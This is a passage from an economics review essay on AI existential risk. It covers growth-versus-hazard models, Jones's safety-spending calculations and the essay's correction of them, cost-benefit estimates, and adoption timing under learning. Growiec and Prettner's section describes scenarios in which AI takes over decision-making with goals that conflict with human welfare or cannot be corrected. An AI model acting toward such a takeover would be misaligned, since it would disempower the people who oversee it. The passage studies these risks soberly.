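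Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ. If γ is above 1, the cumulative hazard stays finite and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. With log utility (γ = 1), the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, so the cumulative hazard grows without bound and catastrophe is certain even under the best policy. A society with log utility, which justifies the largest gambles in Jones's models, therefore never gives up enough consumption here to be safe.

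Growth also has to be fast enough. If technology grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, then in the model, with the illustration's α and β and its γ of 1.5, the power must be greater than 5 for humanity to have any chance of survival. With linear progress, humanity would be certain to die out eventually.

In their illustration, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set growth and the discount rate at 2% and today's hazard at 0.1% a year. The hazard figure is often cited from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. With these values, the hazard keeps rising for about another 25 years and then declines, and the chance of surviving from today onward is about 65%.

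By the paper's formulas, the hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Technology keeps growing at 2%, but consumption grows at only 0.8%, because society gives up an ever larger share of its potential consumption for safety. The argument for faster growth is therefore also an argument for safety spending or restrictions far beyond any that exist today. The paper acknowledges this, and one of its caveats is that growth lowers risk largely by bringing severe regulation sooner.

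The effect of speed is also modest. If technology jumped ahead by ten years today, the chance of survival would rise from about 65% to 65.7%.

### When speed is dangerous

All of this is state risk, but danger can also come from experiments, each of which could end in disaster. The effect of speed on total risk then depends on how the yearly hazard changes with the number of experiments a year. In the 2024 model, the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, as Jones's models of AI implicitly assume, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the years needed for the same progress, so total risk stays the same. Faster progress lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1.

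The last case seems plausible for some technologies. Laboratories in a hurry may skip checks, and several new dangers may be harder to handle if they arrive together than if they arrive one at a time.

A simple formula combines this case with state risk. Let g stand for speed relative to today's, so that g = 2 is twice as fast, and let ζ be 2. The total hazard is then

S/g + Kg,

where S is the state hazard that society would accumulate at today's speed and K is the transition hazard. Going faster shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is lowest when they are equal, so the safest speed is √(S/K). The table gives the total probability of extinction in three invented worlds, the first of which is the earlier example.

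| Speed (today = 1) | S = 0.5, K = 0 | S = 0.5, K = 0.125 | S = 0.05, K = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 65% | 18% |
| 1 | 39% | 46% | 22% |
| 2 | 22% | 39% | 35% |
| 4 | 12% | 46% | 56% |
| Safest speed | As fast as possible | 2 | 0.5 |

In the middle world, society should double its speed but not quadruple it. In the right-hand world, existing technology is fairly safe and new technology is the main danger, so society should slow to half its present speed.

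Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach the same conclusion in the 2025 version. When the hazard is convex in the rate of experimentation (ζ above 1), the safest growth rate can be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". A positive rate can still be very slow. If K is 100 times S, the safest speed is a tenth of today's, which most people would call a near-halt. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's passage and tells its readers that speed is the only way to reduce exposure to danger. The passage doesn't support that, because above the safest rate further speed adds more danger than it removes.

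In the 2024 model, good policy makes faster progress safer. A planner who is already giving up consumption for safety gives up more when progress speeds up. A brief acceleration then reduces total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the illustration's β and γ, this policy response raises the limit on ζ from 1 to 5.

There are two reasons not to rely on this result. First, the higher limit applies only once the planner begins to give up consumption, which is about 25 years away in the illustration. Until then the limit is 1. The authors note that society's complete inaction before that date is an unappealing feature of the model, and that a different hazard function would remove it. Second, the result depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens costs the same whether it protects against ten risky laboratories or one, but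 each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. The authors acknowledge that their formula overstates the savings from shared measures.

### The danger in Jones's formula

A standing extinction risk can be added to Jones's second model as a higher discount rate, because each future year counts for less if humanity may not be there to enjoy it. A risk of 0.1% a year raises the effective rate from 2% to 2.1%. With γ = 2, this lowers welfare without AI from 325 to 308.9. If a successful AI would remove the risk, welfare with AI stays at 341.7, and the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 9.6%. If AI would remove half of the risk, the cutoff is 7.3%. If AI would leave the risk in place, welfare with AI also falls, and the cutoff is 5.0%.

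How much this matters depends on patience. The table repeats the calculation at lower discount rates.

| Effective discount rate, before the standing risk | No other danger | 0.1% a year, AI removes it | 0.1% a year, AI leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 12.6% | 3.7% |
| 0.5% | 2.2% | 18.9% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 50.6% | 1.0% |

Patience still makes people more cautious about AI when there are no other dangers, but it makes them less cautious if AI would remove a permanent danger. So two people who both care a great deal about future generations can reach opposite conclusions about AI because they disagree about nuclear weapons and pandemics.

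When the future is valuable enough, survival is all that counts, and the formula simplifies. If R₀ is the total risk of extinction without AI and R₁ is the total risk that remains after a successful launch, the cutoff is

1 − (1 − R₀)/(1 − R₁).

If AI would end all other dangers, R₁ is zero and the cutoff is R₀, the entire risk that AI removes. For a hazard of 0.1% a year that would end after a century without AI, the cutoff is 9.5%. If the same hazard would last forever, R₀ is 100%, and any chance of survival justifies the gamble. The last row of the table approaches that limit. The yearly size of the danger matters less here than whether the danger would end without AI.

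Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration gives a middle case. The total risk from today onward is about 35%, so an AI that ended all of it would justify a one-off extinction risk of up to 35%. An AI that halved the cumulative hazard would justify up to 19%. An AI that only brought technology forward by ten years would justify up to 1.1%, because a risk of that size would cancel the resulting gain in survival. This last figure is the most useful, because acceleration in the model only brings technology forward. Even if we accept their whole argument for speed, it supports very little extra risk from AI unless AI also brings some specific protection.

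R₀ must also exclude the danger from AI. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of human extinction over the coming century. That estimate covers all dangers, including advanced AI. Using it as the risk without AI would make AI look attractive for removing a danger that AI creates.

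### From general growth to AI

Some readers have taken the paper as a case for faster AI. *AI acceleration*, a *Faster, Please!* newsletter article about the 2024 version, argues that if safe AI takes ten steps to develop, taking them in five years instead of 20 reduces exposure to AI's risks. It also suggests that slowing AI may be the biggest risk.

The paper's result covers only an acceleration that moves all technology forward together, protective as well as dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that speeding up vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may reduce risk more than any change in overall speed. They also give an example of the harm unbalanced acceleration can do, in which the yearly hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that improves on its own schedule, as (1 + t)^(−2). Their formula gives humanity a 37% chance of surviving if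 technology stays where it is, 14% if it grows with the square root of time, and zero if it grows as time to the power 1.5. Stagnation is the safest of the three because the safety factor keeps improving even when technology doesn't.

AI may be closer to this example than to the balanced case. In Gan's model, which covers only the danger from AI itself, slowing development adds months of exposure to the models already in use and leaves the danger of each new step unchanged. A pause, by contrast, removes the danger from new steps for as long as it lasts. This agrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner, but Gan's laboratory can also use extra time for safety research, which reverses the conclusion. At full speed the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the laboratory does safety research first and then develops at the usual pace, the chance can fall to 8%, although everything arrives later. Gan took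 the 75% from a forecasting group's worked example, so the size of the gap is only illustrative. Whether slowing down lowers the risk depends on whether the extra time produces protection, which the ten steps in Faster, Please! leave out.

Speeding up AI might still count as speeding up everything, if AI then accelerated vaccines, pathogen detection and the rest of science. But those gains come after a launch that may carry a one-off risk. Jones's formula with a standing danger is the better tool for this question because it includes such a launch, and the model of state risk does not.

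### If policy fails

Wealth makes the planner safer because the planner acts for everyone. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted by a commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, objects that governments don't behave like that. Fear of falling behind a rival or being conquered can make a country spend on war and dangerous technology however rich it is. Shulman argues that if states could solve that problem, the world could have both low risk and high consumption, and that if they can't, the level of consumption doesn't determine the risk.

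Leigh's lecture explains why governments would spend too little on safety even without hostility between them. Future generations can't vote or pay for their own protection. Each country benefits from the others' safety spending and is tempted to leave it to them. Companies earn more by making technology capable than by making it safe, since much of the benefit of safety goes to rivals and to people not yet born. On this account, growth tends to increase dangerous capability faster than defence.

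Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result about wealth assumes good policy, and cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy is far from optimal. They answer that slowing down reduces total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. Even a government that responds late or too weakly responds more as people get richer.

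That is a fair answer to mild failures. For severe ones, it matters that the paper measures the chance of *ever* suffering a catastrophe. Suppose policy never responds, so that the hazard starts at today's 0.1% and rises in step with technology forever. Catastrophe is then certain at any speed, so speed makes no difference by the paper's measure, but it greatly changes the date. With technology growing at 2% a year, humanity has an even chance of lasting 135 years. That falls to 84 years at 4% growth, and rises to 693 years if technology stops advancing. (These figures use the illustration's hazard with x fixed at 1.) The paper also notes that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when γ is below 1. Anyone who thinks policy will fail badly, and who cares about the next few centuries, has a reason to slow down that the paper's main result doesn't capture.

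Growiec and Prettner raise another difficulty specific to AI. A society becomes more willing to pay for safety as it gets richer, but this may happen too late to change an AI's values if they become fixed early on.

### Whether consumption drives the risk

The philosopher David Thorstad, whose argument Harris (2023) outlines in *Summary*, questions the link between consumption and danger. In the early version of the model, risk comes from consumption, so a society is safer if it consumes less than it could. Thorstad thinks the main risks more plausibly come from the growth of technology. People don't create an engineered pandemic by consuming too much, and consuming less wouldn't obviously prevent one.

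Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote to the 2024 version that the objection applies to the earlier draft and that the new model is robust to it. They are partly right, because in the new model the hazard rises directly with technology, and x can stand for a ban on a dangerous technique as well as for spending. But because β is greater than α, a society that holds its consumption constant while technology advances always becomes safer. Someone who shares Thorstad's view could reject that result, because once a technique for making a pathogen is cheap and widely known, even giving up growth in the rest of the economy might not be enough to contain it.

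The paper defends the assumption by arguing that if β were no greater than α, society could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero. The paper counts that as another way of destroying civilisation, so the speed of growth could not affect the outcome. This argument shows that the conclusion depends on the assumption, but it gives no evidence that the assumption is true. The values of α and β were chosen partly to make the paper's graph clear, and neither was estimated from data. Nobody has measured how far a given sacrifice of consumption reduces the risk of extinction, and without that measurement we can't use the model to determine whether growth makes humanity safer or only brings the catastrophe forward.

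## Models in which society can pay to reduce the risk

The two main papers on paying for AI safety also have no measurement of how much risk a given sacrifice removes. Jones assumes a figure. Growiec and Prettner leave the question open and calculate what people would pay for complete safety.

With his central inputs, Jones recommends spending 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for a decade. But his formula appears to include only a tenth of the cost. With the full cost and the same inputs, the optimal amount is zero. Large budgets become worthwhile again if the risk is about 5% instead of 1%, or if safety spending works much better than Jones assumes.

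### From $100,000 a person to a yearly budget

Jones's opening estimate is that removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, or roughly 14 months of US GDP per person, which is about $85,000 a year. Spread over 20 years, this is $5,000 a year, or 6% of GDP. Spread over ten years, it is 12%. Jones gives a range of 5–10%.

This is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk. If the money would remove only a third of it, they should pay at most a third as much.

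Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If the risk from AI is at least as large, a similar effort to reduce it might be worthwhile.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The 4% of output lost came to about $3,400 a person. At $10 million a life, that was worth paying if it prevented about 112,000 deaths in a population of 330 million. It may well have done so, but we can't tell from the 0.3%, which measures the danger and not how much the lost output reduced it. People also knew that staying at home would lower their chance of infection, whereas no equally reliable precaution exists for AI.

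The pandemic was also short, as Jones acknowledges. If the loss of 4% of GDP lasted one year, it is equivalent to 0.4% a year over a decade. Scaling that up from a 0.3% risk to a 1% risk gives about 1.3% a year, far less than the model recommends. Jones also acknowledges that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

### How Jones models safety spending

The model has one period, usually ten years, during which society can spend on safety. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or poses no further danger. If each of N people spends x, the probability of extinction is

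δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αNx).

The first term is risk that no amount of spending can remove, and the second shrinks as spending rises. To set α, Jones asks what fraction ξ of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on safety.

| Input | Central value | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no safety spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 0.5 | 0–1 |
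| Effectiveness (ξ) | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |
| Curvature (γ) | 2 | Fixed |
| Yearly discount factor | 0.99 | Fixed |
| Weight on future generations | 0 | Fixed |

With the central values, each year's worth of GDP spent on reducing the risk halves the removable risk that remains. The first cuts the total risk from 1% to 0.75% and the second to 0.625%, but the total never falls below 0.5%.

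Society chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV,

where y is income, V is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts it to the present. At the best level of spending, the last dollar's cost in lost consumption equals its benefit in extra survival:

e^(αNx) = αN × φδ₀ × βV/u′(y − x).

A life is worth 180 years of consumption today, but people will be ten years older when the danger arrives. Adjusting for their age and discounting reduces this value to about 122 years. Solving the equation with these values reproduces Jones's spending figure of 15.8% of GDP, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

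Jones then varies the inputs one at a time. The recommended share is 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if the risk is 2%. The share falls from its baseline to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and to 7.2% if effectiveness is 0.2. Counting the welfare of one future generation the size of today's population raises the share to 29.5%.

In ten million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the table, the recommended share of GDP averages 8.1%. It is at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. If the initial risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7%, and the recommended share is zero in only 13% of runs. The Australian Treasury lecture wrongly presents the 8% simulation average as Jones's baseline, which is almost twice as high.

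### The missing nine years of cost

The 15.8% is inconsistent with the paper's opening estimate. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP. Consumption and GDP start out equal in the model, so this costs each person about $89,000 at Jones's consumption figure of $56,000. In return, the risk falls by a third of a percentage point, worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

The discrepancy seems to come from a mismatch of units. In the risk function, one unit of income is ten years' GDP, but the value of life is 180 single years of consumption, which should be 18 in the same ten-year units. The formula therefore gives survival ten times too much weight relative to the cost of safety.

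The mismatch also appears in the approximation Jones uses to explain the result. He calculates that removing all of the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP, subtracts 20 percentage points to allow for limited effectiveness, and gets 40% of GDP. But society would pay this share in each of the ten years. If complete success is worth 60% of one year's GDP, society should pay at most 6% a year.

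To correct the formula, we can divide the value of life by the number of years in the period. The table compares the results at different levels of risk, with the other inputs at their central values. The switching value is the lowest effectiveness at which any spending is worthwhile. We calculated all the figures from Jones's equations, except the shares at 1% and 2%, which are the published ones.

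| Risk with no spending | Share of GDP, Jones's formula | Share of GDP, full cost | Switching value of ξ, Jones's formula | Switching value of ξ, full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% | 0.02 | 0.15 |

For a ten-year period, correcting the units has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's 15.8% is the right answer for a 10% risk. The paper's conclusion still partly holds, because the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites has a median estimate of 5% or 10%. Someone who accepts those estimates and the other inputs should still want to spend between 8% and 16% of GDP. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should not, unless they also value future generations. Counting one future generation, as Jones does in his last variation, raises the share at a 1% risk to 4.9%.

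With the correction, we estimate that spending would be worthwhile in only about 15% of the selfish runs, compared with 67% in the paper. That share would rise to about half if the simulations allowed an initial risk as high as 10%.

These results come from the March 2025 version, and Jones's slides from August 2025 repeat them. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), still says that at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases considered. The slides end by proposing a smaller amount, a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion. At the central value for effectiveness, justifying even that amount requires a risk of about 2.4% when the formula includes the full cost.

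### What effectiveness of 0.5 means

The result that society should spend nothing on safety also depends on the shape of the risk function. In Jones's formula, the first billion dollars reduces risk hardly more than the hundredth billion does, so if a lot of safety isn't worth buying, usually none is. Real safety work probably includes some cheap measures that remove a lot of risk, followed by more expensive ones that remove less.

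Jones gives a rough calculation that allows for this, assuming that each 1% increase in safety spending lowers the risk by 0.01%. Multiplying 0.01 by the 1% risk and the 180-year value of life gives 1.8% of GDP. This figure has the same unit problem, and correcting it gives 0.18% a year, or about $50 billion for the United States. So with a 1% risk, recommended spending is zero under one assumption about returns and about $50 billion a year under another. Jones has no data to show which assumption is right.

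The slides list slowing down to do safety research and focusing on narrow AI as possible strategies, both with question marks, but the model doesn't connect ξ to either. In the model, society can gain safety only by spending money, while in Bostrom's timing models safety comes from waiting. If safety research mostly needs time or access to more advanced systems, a bigger budget may have little effect.

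### Why a risk can be worth taking and worth reducing

The correction changes how much Jones recommends spending, but it doesn't create a conflict with *The A.I. Dilemma*. In that paper's second model, with γ = 2 and 10% growth, welfare is 341.7 with AI and 325 without it. A 1% risk of extinction lowers welfare with AI to 338.3, so launching is still better. Cutting the risk to 0.67% would raise it to 339.4. Whether that improvement is worth buying depends on its price, not on welfare without AI.

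The spending paper takes AI's development as given, so the benefits of AI can't count as a reason to accept the risk. They only make survival more valuable, which is a reason to spend more on safety. A longer and richer life after AI therefore justifies more risk in the launch model and more safety spending in the spending model.

Curvature hardly matters here, unlike in the launch models. It has no effect on whether to spend anything, because that choice depends on the value of consumption before any spending. It affects how much to spend only because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. With Jones's formula and a fixed value of life, the recommended share is 18% for log utility and 14% for γ = 3. The recommendation depends mainly on the size of the removable risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending.

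### The ordinary cost-benefit case

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also set aside most of the theory. They assess a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters using the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution.

They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, or five-ninths of a world population of nine billion. The reduction would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average. At a low value of $7 million a life, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%.

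The benefits exceed the cost even though the calculation leaves out people in other countries. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans already alive, so the case doesn't depend on valuing future generations. If the risk falls by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are more than five times the cost. If the calculation also uses a more typical value of life and a 3% discount rate, they are more than 20 times the cost.

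Under the cautious settings, the switching value is a risk reduction of about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley use a thought experiment to argue that the package would exceed it. They imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the assumption easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

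AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package's roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. The pandemic measures could pay for themselves just by preventing pandemics like Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. There are no comparable past losses to justify the AI spending, but on the cautious settings, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

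The effectiveness in Jones's central case would not meet even that standard. If spending a year's GDP, about $28 trillion, removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, then spending $10 billion removes only about one part in 800,000. Spending $400 billion would remove 0.005 points, which is a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume for their whole package and a hundredth of what they consider realistic.

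If $400 billion removes 0.1 percentage points of AI risk, as their more cautious figure implies, Jones's model gives an optimal budget of about 1.4% of GDP a year. This assumes the 1% risk and counts the full cost. Jones's conclusion that society should spend at least 1% of GDP could therefore be right even at a low risk, but only if safety spending is far more effective than his own range allows.

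### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner study transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Their scenarios branch at four points. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁, and then takes over decision-making with probability p₂. After a takeover, its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, it may still be unable to correct its goals as circumstances change, with probability p₄. Either failure leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment, so

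p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If every probability is one half, p(doom) is 19%. The April 2026 version lists combinations with totals from 0.01% to 95%, to match published estimates by AI researchers and company leaders. Growiec and Prettner stress that the four components are their own illustrations, not those people's views. They ask how much risk a planner should accept, without choosing a combination.

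The good outcome, called cornucopia, requires an AI that takes over and has lasting good intentions. The paper argues that without a takeover, human decision-makers would slow the economy down. Growth is 1.75% a year without a takeover and 20–30% with one, which is in line with the historical growth of computing power. The paper also tests rates from 5% to 40%. Some of the bad outcomes kill everyone immediately. In others, the side effects of growth build up, or the AI stops working after people have come to depend on it.

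The calculations leave out an option that many people would prefer, which is building useful AI and keeping it under control. In the scenarios, transformative AI without a takeover raises growth somewhat and carries no extinction risk from AI, but the calculations still give that world 1.75% growth, so the choice is between a takeover and ordinary growth. With the newer settings, raising growth in that world to 5% would lower the highest acceptable risk from a takeover from 0.28% to about 0.17%.

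Welfare is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(C(t)) × M(t) dt,

where ρ is the discount rate and M(t) is the probability that humanity has survived to time t. Utility has the CRRA form, with consumption C measured as a multiple of subsistence. It is zero at subsistence and zero after death. Unlike Jones, Growiec and Prettner have no separate constant to set the value of being alive, so that value depends on how far consumption is above subsistence.

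### When the planner refuses to build

The table gives the only conditions under which the planner would build transformative AI, assuming 3% discounting and 30% growth.

| Form of the danger | March 2025 version (γ = 2) | April 2026 version (γ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction at a known date | At least 379 years away | At least 196 years away |
| Immediate, one-off risk | Below about 0.001% | Below 0.28% |
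| Immediate risk, then a delayed one | With a 30% chance of each, the delayed danger must be at least 1,785 years away | With an immediate risk of 0.003%, the chance of extinction after 50 years must be below 1.2% |
| Hazard that keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption | Never build | Never build |

The first two rows contain nearly the same information. At a 3% discount rate, welfare after year 196 makes up about 0.28% of the total, so losing all of it for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. With log utility, the planner would accept certain extinction after 42 years in exchange for 30% growth.

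The 1,785-year result is wrong. A 30% chance of immediate extinction reduces expected welfare by 30%, while the same planner accepts a loss of at most 0.001%. No delay in the second danger could make up for that, so the correct answer was "never". The 2026 version replaces this case with one that has a valid solution.

The "never" in the last row is also wrong, but in the opposite direction. As the hazard shrinks towards zero, welfare with AI approaches its level with no danger, which is higher than welfare without AI, so some small hazard must be acceptable. Growiec and Prettner's solver found no such value, and they took this to mean that the planner would refuse AI at any level of risk. Their formulas imply that the planner should build if the hazard starts below about one in 23,000 a year with γ = 1.5, or about one in 5.6 million with γ = 2. The 2026 version adds a hazard that rises but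 levels off. In that case, the planner with γ = 1.5 accepts up to about 0.009% a year.

### The subsistence level behind the refusals

The limits are very low because starting consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, as calculated earlier, which makes the value of life high. At Jones's consumption figure of $56,000 a person, subsistence would be about $1.20 a *year*. The 47,000 may be consumption in dollars, with subsistence set at one dollar.

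The table applies their formula to higher subsistence levels. The brackets give the value of a year of life, in years of consumption.

| Subsistence per year | Cutoff, γ = 1.5 | Cutoff, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.20 (implied) | 0.28% (430) | 0.00115% (47,000) |
| $100 | 2.6% (45) | 0.10% (560) |
| $800 | 7.4% (15) | 0.8% (69) |
| $3,500 | 16% (6) | 3.4% (15) |

At $800 a year, a little over $2 a day, the planner with γ = 1.5 accepts a 7.4% risk. At $3,500 a year, a year of life is worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's model, and the planner accepts a 16% risk. Raising the amount from $800 to $3,500 also shortens the wait for a certain extinction from 196 years to about 63.

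The subsistence level also explains most of the difference between the two versions. Lowering γ from 2 to 1.5 multiplied the published cutoff by about 240, but it also cut the implied value of a year of life from 47,000 years' consumption to 430. With that value held at six years' consumption, the same change in γ only doubles the cutoff, from 7.8% to 16%.

Both versions still conclude that the planner would likely avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it is almost completely safe. Growiec and Prettner attribute this conclusion to a realistic degree of risk aversion, but it also depends on the subsistence level.

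### Paying for a guarantee

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption people would give up, every year forever, to make cornucopia certain. With γ above 1, they would give up almost all of it. With log utility, 3% discounting and 30% growth, they would give up 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and 92% to avoid certain extinction in 100 years. For the United States, 92% of consumption is $17.3 trillion a year at 2023 levels.

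Unlike the refusals, these numbers don't depend on the extreme value of life. For an immediate risk p and log utility, their formula gives the share of consumption as

1 − e^(−p × (log c₀ + g/ρ)),

where c₀ is initial consumption as a multiple of subsistence and g is growth with AI. Here log c₀ is also the value of a year of life, and it is about 10.8. Replacing it with Jones's 6 lowers the share only from 87.5% to 80%.

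Rapid growth makes such a large payment tolerable. An economy growing at 30% a year is eight times as large after seven years, so someone who gives up 87.5% of their consumption would then consume as much as they do today. Growth is slow now, so a government can't treat the figure as a current budget. Safety work also has to succeed before a takeover, while the payments in the calculation begin at the takeover and continue forever.

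Most importantly, Growiec and Prettner assume that the payment is certain to eliminate the risk. They have no equivalent of Jones's ξ, so they can't say whether any real programme is worth its cost. The 87.5% is the most people would pay for complete success. Growiec and Prettner conclude that current spending is far too low, citing an estimate that about $50 million was spent in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. That conclusion is plausible because the gap is enormous, but it still needs some evidence that more money would reduce the risk.

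The 2026 version finds that people would pay at least 10% of consumption a year even under settings meant to match the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate that the risk is below 0.01%. At 3% discounting and 30% growth, they would pay 25%. But these figures assume that the takeover has already happened, after which the chance of doom is about 2%. In the scenario that matches LeCun's estimate, a takeover has only a 0.5% chance of happening. By the formula above, removing an immediate risk of 0.01% is worth about 0.2% of consumption.

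## Learning about harm: delay first or adopt first

In most of the models so far, the planner has a fixed estimate of the danger from AI. If society can learn more before committing itself, the best choice depends on how it learns. Information comes with time in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, which favours delay, but it comes from using AI in Gans's model, which favours adopting sooner.

### When time reveals the danger

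*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024; first circulated as an NBER working paper in July 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage each year, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

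In the paper's numerical example, society starts out believing there is a 20% probability that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it strikes at a rate of 5% a year, so each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. The probability falls to 8% after 20 such years and to 3% after 40. Society learns this at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

Let Q_O and Q_N be a sector's output with the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N their growth rates, and ρ the discount rate. Let p be the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ the rate at which it would strike, η the chance that a sector can't switch back, and d the yearly damage as a multiple of Q_N. A sector should adopt the new technology if

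Q_N − Q_O > pλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output this year. The right side is the chance that a disaster happens this year and traps the sector, multiplied by what the sector would then lose. As p falls and the new technology's advantage grows, sectors meet the condition in order from least to most harmful, so adoption is gradual.

The caution here comes from irreversibility. It cannot come from the curvature of utility, as it often does in Jones's models, because the planner is risk-neutral. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and society should adopt the new technology as soon as it is better than the old one.

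In the example, the old technology grows at 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, half the sectors can't switch back, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

The paper's most surprising result is that the better technology is adopted more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. Damages grow with the technology's capabilities, so a faster-growing technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so permanent damage matters much more than a few years' delay.

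The result holds only if damages are both proportional to the technology's capabilities and larger than the output it produces. If damages are smaller than output, faster growth speeds up adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman show in their *Online Appendix* (2024) that the same is true if damages stay the same size while the technology improves. They consider proportional damages more realistic for AI because many of its feared misuses become more harmful as it becomes more capable.

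The next table changes one input at a time and gives the years until full adoption, calculated from their formulas.

| Inputs | New technology grows at 2.6% | New technology grows at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 43 | 59 |
| Discount rate of 5% instead of 4% | 36 | 32 |
| One sector in ten can't switch back, instead of half | 22 | 34 |
| Damages stay at their starting size | 21 | 10 |

The paradox also depends on the discount rate, which at 4% is only just above the 3.8% growth rate. This small gap makes the present value of permanent damage extremely large. If the discount rate is above about 4.5%, the faster-growing technology reaches full adoption first. Even with the published inputs, the faster-growing technology starts to spread after 9 years and the slower-growing one after 18, and the slower-growing one overtakes it in adoption only around year 22. The case for gradual adoption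 is therefore much more robust than the claim that better technology should spread more slowly.

### When only use reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman justify learning without adoption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning from real-world use. He argues that lab learning works well for drugs and building materials but less well where AI changes how people behave. A social media algorithm could look harmless at first but have wide effects once millions of people have adapted to it.

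Gans's model has two periods, and invented numbers can show how the source of information changes its recommendation. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two years, but there is a 30% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 a year. A year of AI is worth 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 on average, so a society that could never learn more would not adopt it. If society learns by the second year whether AI is harmful, and can withdraw it if so, the second year is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 on average. Without discounting, the totals for the two years are as follows.

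| How society learns the truth | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time reveals it, with or without use | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Only use reveals it | 0.5 | 0 |

Adopting now brings an expected loss of 0.2 in the first year and an expected gain of 0.7 in the second, however society learns whether AI is harmful. If society would find out just by waiting, it should wait, because it would get the same information without the first-year loss. If it can find out only by using AI, it should adopt now, because a year later it would face the same 30% risk and again decide against AI.

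An imperfect laboratory test can still justify waiting. If the test detects a real harm with probability q, waiting is worth 0.9q − 0.2, which is more than adopting now is worth if q is above 78%.

This assumes that society can withdraw AI. If it can't, adopting now has an expected value of −0.4, and waiting is better in both rows. The table below gives the highest probability of harm at which society should adopt AI in the first year. It assumes the same benefit and damage, and a perfect laboratory test.

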